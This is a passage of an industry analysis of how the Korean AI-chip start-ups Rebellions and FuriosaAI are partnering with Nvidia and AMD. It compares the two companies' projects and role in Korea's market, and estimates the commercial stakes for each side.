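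One drawback of working with Nvidia is having to share technical information. Before the agreement, someone in the industry told 권 (2026), in *[사이드B] '엔비디아 대항마' 리벨리온, 젠슨 황 손잡나…GPU+NPU 협력 주목* that companies connecting their chips have to know something about each other's technology, and that it is hard to decide how much to reveal. 권 compares this with CUDA, which Nvidia lets developers use while keeping control of the core technology. The fees and restrictions in Rebellions' licence are not public.

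AMD's counterpart is UALink, an open standard that no single company controls. That appeals to start-ups worried about control, but Nvidia's racks and switches can already accept outside chips, while AMD has not offered to include Korean companies' chips in Helios.

### Rebellions between the two companies

Rebellions has always presented itself as a challenger to Nvidia, and the Korean press often calls it "K-Nvidia". Huang recently asked its founders who they were rebelling against. Oh Jin-wook, the co-founder and chief technology officer, said they laughed and answered, "Nvidia, in the end." In March the National Growth Fund chose Rebellions for its first direct investment, 250 billion won (about $190 million).

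Park met Huang in August at Nvidia's headquarters in Santa Clara, California. *'K-반도체' 대표주자 리벨리온, 엔비디아와 손잡나…박성현 대표·젠슨 황 회동* (이, 2026) reported the meeting on 24 August and raised the possibility of a partnership, an investment or a takeover. Neither side disclosed what they discussed, and Rebellions said in September that it had nothing to confirm. One industry source thought they were sounding each other out, perhaps about whether a Rebellions NPU could make an Nvidia GPU system faster or more efficient.

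A takeover of Rebellions would have been difficult. If its technology counts as a national strategic technology, a foreign buyer needs the industry ministry's approval. Kwon recalled that FuriosaAI had turned down an offer from Meta in 2025.

Earlier reports had listed Rebellions as a guest at AMD's roundtable on 7 October, but 권 and 황 report that it did not attend because Park and other senior executives were abroad on business. A scheduling conflict is plausible, since the change in Su's schedule had moved the roundtable forward by a day. No published evidence shows that Rebellions had already chosen Nvidia, though readers could easily infer it because 권 and 황 mention the August meeting with Huang immediately after explaining the absence.

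The 9 November agreement is much better evidence of where Rebellions is heading, at least with the R200. Under the plan, Nvidia's GPUs will do the prefill, Rebellions' NPUs will do the decoding, and SK Telecom will test the system's performance and stability in its own data centre (박 and 윤, 2026, *엔비디아 손잡은 韓 기업들…AI 반도체·로봇·자율주행 협력 가속*).

SK Telecom's position helps explain the agreement. It has held a stake in Rebellions since its chip affiliate, Sapeon, merged with the start-up in 2024. Its parent group is due to receive 50,000 Nvidia GPUs, which gives SK Telecom a reason to want an NPU that connects to them. None of the three companies has said that the agreement prevents Rebellions from working with AMD.

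The two projects differ more in their details than in their aim:

| | AMD's project | Nvidia's project |
|---|---|---|
| MOU signed | 4 November | 9 November |
| Korean NPU | FuriosaAI's RNGD, in volume production | Rebellions' R200, its next chip |
| Division of work | Not announced | Prefill on GPUs, decode on NPUs |
| Connection | Not announced; RNGD has only PCIe | NVLink Fusion |
| Site | Probably MangoBoost's, in Gangnam | SK Telecom's AI data centre |
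| Intended use | "Real AI tasks" | SK Telecom's model A.X K2 and a public AI service, both under consideration |

AMD's project could produce results sooner, because its NPU already exists and the partners have set a date of spring 2027. Nvidia's project has a clearer technical plan and a much larger operator. SK Telecom also plans to make money from it by selling tokens to ordinary companies over the internet. Its technology chief, Chung Suk-geun, said these companies would face a very high barrier if they had to buy NPUs and run their own data centres. MangoBoost's Mango Inference takes the same approach on a far smaller scale.

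Other Korean companies are working with both AMD and Nvidia. Just after signing with AMD, FuriosaAI was one of 22 start-ups at a forum that Nvidia and the ministry held during AI Day. Upstage, which is installing AMD's MI355 GPUs, also attended, and Nvidia announced at the event that it would invest more in the company (The Korea Times' *Nvidia, SKT, Rebellions to jointly establish heterogeneous computing system for AI* (2026)). Nvidia also plans to invest in the Korean start-ups Point2 Technology, Motif Technologies and RLWRLD.

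The ministry is just as even-handed. Ryu spoke at AMD's event on 4 November, and Lee Do-kyu, head of the ministry's ICT policy office, attended Nvidia's signing on 9 November, where he said the MOU had to lead to visible results in foreign markets. The government probably doesn't mind which American company helps sell Korean NPUs.

### The commercial case

AMD could gain a wider range of systems to sell. Its partners could supply RNGD servers to older buildings that can't take a Helios rack, and AMD would still sell the CPUs in them.

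Government work may be worth more. A supplier that can show its GPUs working with a Korean chip should have a better chance in the reference projects the ministry will support from 2027. For about three months after the July agreement, AMD could present itself as the American company open to Korean NPUs, but Nvidia can now make the same claim.

Companies such as Upstage and Moreh also give AMD a less visible benefit in software by doing part of the work of getting models to run well on its GPUs. 권 reports that Su told the November event that AMD believes AI needs open platforms and close cooperation. Openness is also a way for AMD to get help from outside engineers as it tries to catch up with CUDA.

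The NPU makers mainly need proof that their chips work in real services. Park told a debate at the National Assembly on 10 September that the most important thing is a chance to handle real traffic over a long period. 권 argues that experience running alongside Nvidia's GPUs would help Rebellions get into the data centres of large American technology companies. The same reasoning applies to AMD, whose customers include Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. But those companies own many more Nvidia GPUs, so a successful test with Nvidia would apply to more of their machines.

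RNGD fits an ordinary PCIe slot and can exchange data over Ethernet, so FuriosaAI could later use what it learns in the AMD cluster to work with Nvidia's GPU servers. An R200 system built for MGX racks would be harder to adapt to AMD's equipment.

### Rivalry, dependence and scale

NPUs compete with AMD's own inference GPUs for data-centre space and money. AMD's newest GPU probably also uses less electricity than RNGD for decode. AMD's sales staff therefore have little reason to recommend a Korean chip while they have GPUs to sell, unless a building can't support the GPU or a government project requires an NPU.

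A shortage of GPUs could change that. Suppose an MI455X spends 70% of its time on decode. If NPUs took over all the decoding, the GPU could process 3.3 times as many prompts, and AMD's customers would get more from each scarce stack of HBM4. Judging by memory speed, though, it would take about 36 RNGD cards to keep up with each GPU. All 40,000 cards FuriosaAI plans to make in 2027 would support only about 1,100 GPUs, or 15 Helios racks. HyperAccel's Bertha might add to that supply, but AMD can't rely on Korean NPUs to ease a shortage any time soon.

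Nvidia has the same conflict of interest. It already sells a decode chip that uses Groq's technology, so Rebellions will have to show SK Telecom that the R200 is cheaper to run or has some other advantage.

The start-ups also risk depending too much on one foreign supplier. This risk is fairly small for FuriosaAI at present, because its cards contain no AMD technology and it could build its server with another company's CPUs if AMD lost interest. Rebellions is taking a bigger risk, because replacing a connection built into a chip requires a new chip. If Nvidia raised its fees or dropped the programme, Rebellions could lose a couple of years.

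Park argues that Korea doesn't have to make every part itself, as long as it owns the key technology and keeps control of the data and infrastructure. He is probably right that a start-up can't afford to develop a whole rack, but Rebellions would still be exposed if Nvidia changed its terms. An ordinary PCIe or Ethernet connection on the R200 would protect Rebellions, since it could then sell the chip for other systems as well.

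Korean NPUs are also very unlikely to affect Nvidia's sales in the next few years. At an assumed $10,000 each, FuriosaAI's 40,000 cards would bring in $400 million, less than 0.1% of Nvidia's annual revenue at its current rate. Even the plan for 260,000 GPUs is modest for Nvidia. At an assumed $40,000 each, the GPUs would bring in $10.4 billion over several quarters, equal to about 9% of one quarter's revenue.

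The same $10.4 billion is more than AMD's data-centre revenue in its record third quarter, so Korea is a much more valuable market to AMD than to Nvidia. If AMD won a tenth of the next programme of that size, it would gain about $1 billion, an eighth of its latest quarterly data-centre revenue, while Nvidia would lose less than 1% of a quarter's sales.
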